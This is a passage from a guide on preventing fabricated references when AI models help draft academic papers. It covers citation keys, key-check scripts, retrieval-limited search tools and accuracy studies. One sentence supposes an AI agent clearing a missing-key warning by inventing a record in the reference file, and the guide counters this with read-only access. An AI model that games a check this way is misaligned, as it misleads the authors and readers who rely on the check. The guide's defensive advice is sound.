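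The authors started with PubMed numbers, so they had probably chosen real papers. But a PubMed number doesn't contain a paper's title or authors, and Copilot apparently generated those details instead of looking them up. PubMed or a reference manager would have returned the correct record for each number within seconds.

A record can also be wrong at its source. The false AugMix title probably came from OpenReview's "cite" button, so an author who clicked it would have followed the third step and still saved the wrong title. According to Xu and colleagues, Google Scholar counted 220 citations of the false version. The paper's first page shows the correct title, so authors should compare each record with the first page of its paper when they save it.

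Authors should also save the bibliographic record for the version they read. Of the 250 quantum computing papers that Rao and Callison-Burch first sampled, 44.8% had both an arXiv version and a journal version. The two versions can differ in title, year and content, so a reference that mixes their details may not match either one.

### Letting the model write only a key

A reference file gives each record a short key, such as `hendrycks2020augmix`. The draft contains only the key, and software replaces it with the citation and builds the reference list. LaTeX works this way. Authors who need a Word document can draft in plain text and convert it with Pandoc, a free program that recognises keys in the form `[@key]`. The instruction to the model might be:

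```
Cite sources only by the keys in the attached file, in the form [@key].
Do not type references, years or page numbers yourself.
If no source in the file supports a sentence, write [SOURCE NEEDED].
```

The last line gives the model an alternative to inventing something. Without that line, a model may cite the closest available source for a sentence that no available source supports.

Models do not follow such instructions perfectly. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, up to 1.2% of a model's citations matched none of the supplied records. A short program can find these cases:

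```
cited = all keys in the draft
saved = all keys in the reference file

report keys in cited but not in saved    # no record exists
report keys in saved but not in cited    # the draft never uses them
report "et al.", DOIs and years in brackets outside a key
```

The third check matters because a model can write "(Smith et al., 2023)" as ordinary text. The software that generates the reference list ignores such text, so it gives no missing-key warning if the citation is invented.

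An AI agent that can edit the reference file could clear a warning about a missing key by adding an invented record. Authors can prevent this by giving the agent a read-only copy of the file.

A citation key does not include page numbers. In LaTeX, `\cite[p. 42]{key}` prints whatever page the model typed, so the page can be wrong even when the bibliography record is correct. Authors should therefore add page numbers themselves from their notes.

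### Tools that can cite only what they retrieved

Academic search tools such as Consensus and Undermind apply the same principle automatically, using labels on the retrieved records instead of keys. If a label matches no retrieved record, the tool can make the model rewrite the passage.

If the tool's code rejects every citation label that doesn't match a retrieved record and copies every printed detail from those records, each printed reference will match a retrieved record. A nonexistent paper can then appear only if the database already has a record for it. This protection depends on the code, because a model that is only instructed to cite retrieved papers can still cite others.

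Tay describes the design's limits. The database may contain false or inaccurate records. The model may also label a statement R1 when it came from R2, or cite the right paper but exaggerate its findings. General chatbots can't easily adopt the design when they search the open web, because they have no fixed collection of publication records to check against.

Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, measured how much a reference's accuracy depends on whether the model or software writes its details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find 104 computer science papers from incomplete descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". It did this in three ways: with web search alone, by searching DBLP and writing the entry itself, and by searching DBLP and having software save the record directly to a file. The table gives averages over three runs.

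| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes entry | DBLP, software saves record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper, all main details correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, missing details or authors | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Right paper, false details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, changing "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad". With DBLP, it added no false details but often left out the DOI, volume or page numbers. Saving the record directly avoided both problems. The test could not detect mistakes in DBLP itself because Szeider also took the correct answers from DBLP.

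Almost one in six directly saved records was for the wrong paper. Such a record is complete and accurate, so it would pass an existence check. Many of Szeider's descriptions fitted several papers, and the model had no way to get clarification. Authors who have already opened the paper can avoid this error by saving the record with the paper's identifier.

A similar method can repair references that a model has already written. Rao and Callison-Burch built a program called clibib, which gets a record from the translation server that the reference manager Zotero uses. They tested two ways of using it:

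- **Separate lookup:** A program fetched the record, and the model then corrected its earlier entry against it. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the model spoiled 0.8% of the fields that had been correct.
- **Lookup during the search:** GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 called clibib themselves while searching the web. They spoiled 4.8% of the correct fields.

The 78.3% figure probably overstates how well the program would do in ordinary use. The program had each paper's known web address or DOI, but an author repairing a model's list would first have to find it. The correct answers also came partly from the same Zotero server. The scoring compared only the first author's surname, so it missed errors in coauthors' names.

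### Real references that are still unsuitable

All 100 references in Tay's test, 50 each from Consensus and Undermind, were real. The checking service, Scholar Sidekick, matched 93 of them and found minor errors in 14 of those, mostly in the year or venue. It flagged the other seven for reasons including missing DOIs, titles from other versions and a shortened title ("Unseen" for "Cite Unseen").

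Even if a check of 100 references finds no fabrications, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The way these tools work is a stronger reason to expect few fabrications. Tay also cites two 2024 studies that found essentially no invented references in tools of this kind, though the tools have changed since then.

Newer tests support the same conclusion but do not settle how often such tools fail. *CiteLLM* (2026) describes a system that searches for five references to support each sentence in a manuscript. All the references it gave were real, whereas ChatGPT with internet access often gave invalid ones. The system's developers ran this test, so an independent one could be less favourable. Authors who search for support after writing a sentence may also be tempted to keep the claim and look for a paper that seems to fit it.

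A real reference may not be useful either. In *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* (2026), a human reviewer considered only 14 of the 50 different sources from Consensus usable, and 15 of the 68 from Perplexity. Some of the tools' sources came from predatory journals, which charge authors fees but provide little genuine review. At Consensus's rate, an author would have to look through about 143 suggestions to find 40 usable papers.

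### A paper with 40 references

Suppose an author is writing a machine learning paper with 40 references. Of these, 36 have a DOI or an arXiv number. The other four are two workshop papers, a thesis and an old book.

The author searches for papers, reads them and notes the passages to cite. A reference manager imports 36 records from their identifiers, and the author types the other four from the works themselves. Comparing all 40 records with the title pages takes about 40 minutes, at one minute each. The comparison might reveal a false title, like the AugMix one, or an arXiv record for a paper the author read in its journal version.

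The model then drafts the text from the author's notes and cites the sources 62 times. If 1.2% of those citations use an unknown key, the program will report about one. The author replaces that citation or removes the sentence, and the software prints the reference list.

With this procedure, the author spends 40 minutes comparing records, instead of the four hours allowed in the earlier example for checking a list written from memory. The procedure does not save any reading time.

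Software cannot settle everything, so the author still has to check these points:

- **Support:** Each of the 62 citations has to match the passage in the notes. If the author made errors as often as published medical papers do, about ten would be wrong. Having the passages ready should help, but none of these studies measures by how much.
- **Typed records:** The two workshop papers, the thesis and the book may have no database record that could reveal a typing error.
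- **Page numbers:** A page number next to a quotation has to match the version in the reference list.
- **Suitability:** A paper may be too weak for the claim, or its journal may have retracted it since the author saved the record.
- **Late changes:** The author has to run the key check again after every round of AI editing. It would catch a new reference that the tool added as ordinary text or with an unknown key, but not a saved source that the tool moved to the wrong sentence.

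### Books, archives and sources without records

The procedure works best where databases cover most of the literature, and coverage can be incomplete even for recent papers. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, 11.1% of the models' clibib lookups found nothing. The share was 2.8% in quantum computing but 18.2% in AI, where many workshop papers and preprints have no DOI or are not yet in the databases. All the papers in the test came from well-known journals and conferences, so coverage of theses, local reports and old books is likely to be worse.

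For a recent book, the writer can look up the ISBN, the number that identifies one edition. The record usually describes the whole book, so it may lack a chapter's author, title and page numbers. Page numbers can also differ between editions, so the writer needs the record for the edition they used. For older books without an ISBN, a library catalogue is usually the best source.

Archival documents often have no record to import, so the author has to write one by hand, with the archive, collection, box, folder and date. The model can still cite the document by its key, which prevents the model from changing these details, but whether they are correct to begin with depends entirely on the author's care.

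Search tools that cite only retrieved papers are least useful in fields that rely on books and archives, such as history. They can't cite a work outside their database, so a historian who relies on one may get a list of journal articles even if the standard work is a book. The historian has to find the missing works through library catalogues, archive guides and other historians' footnotes, then add them to the reference file. If the historian photographs each archival document with its box and folder labels, an editor can check the reference even when no database lists the document.
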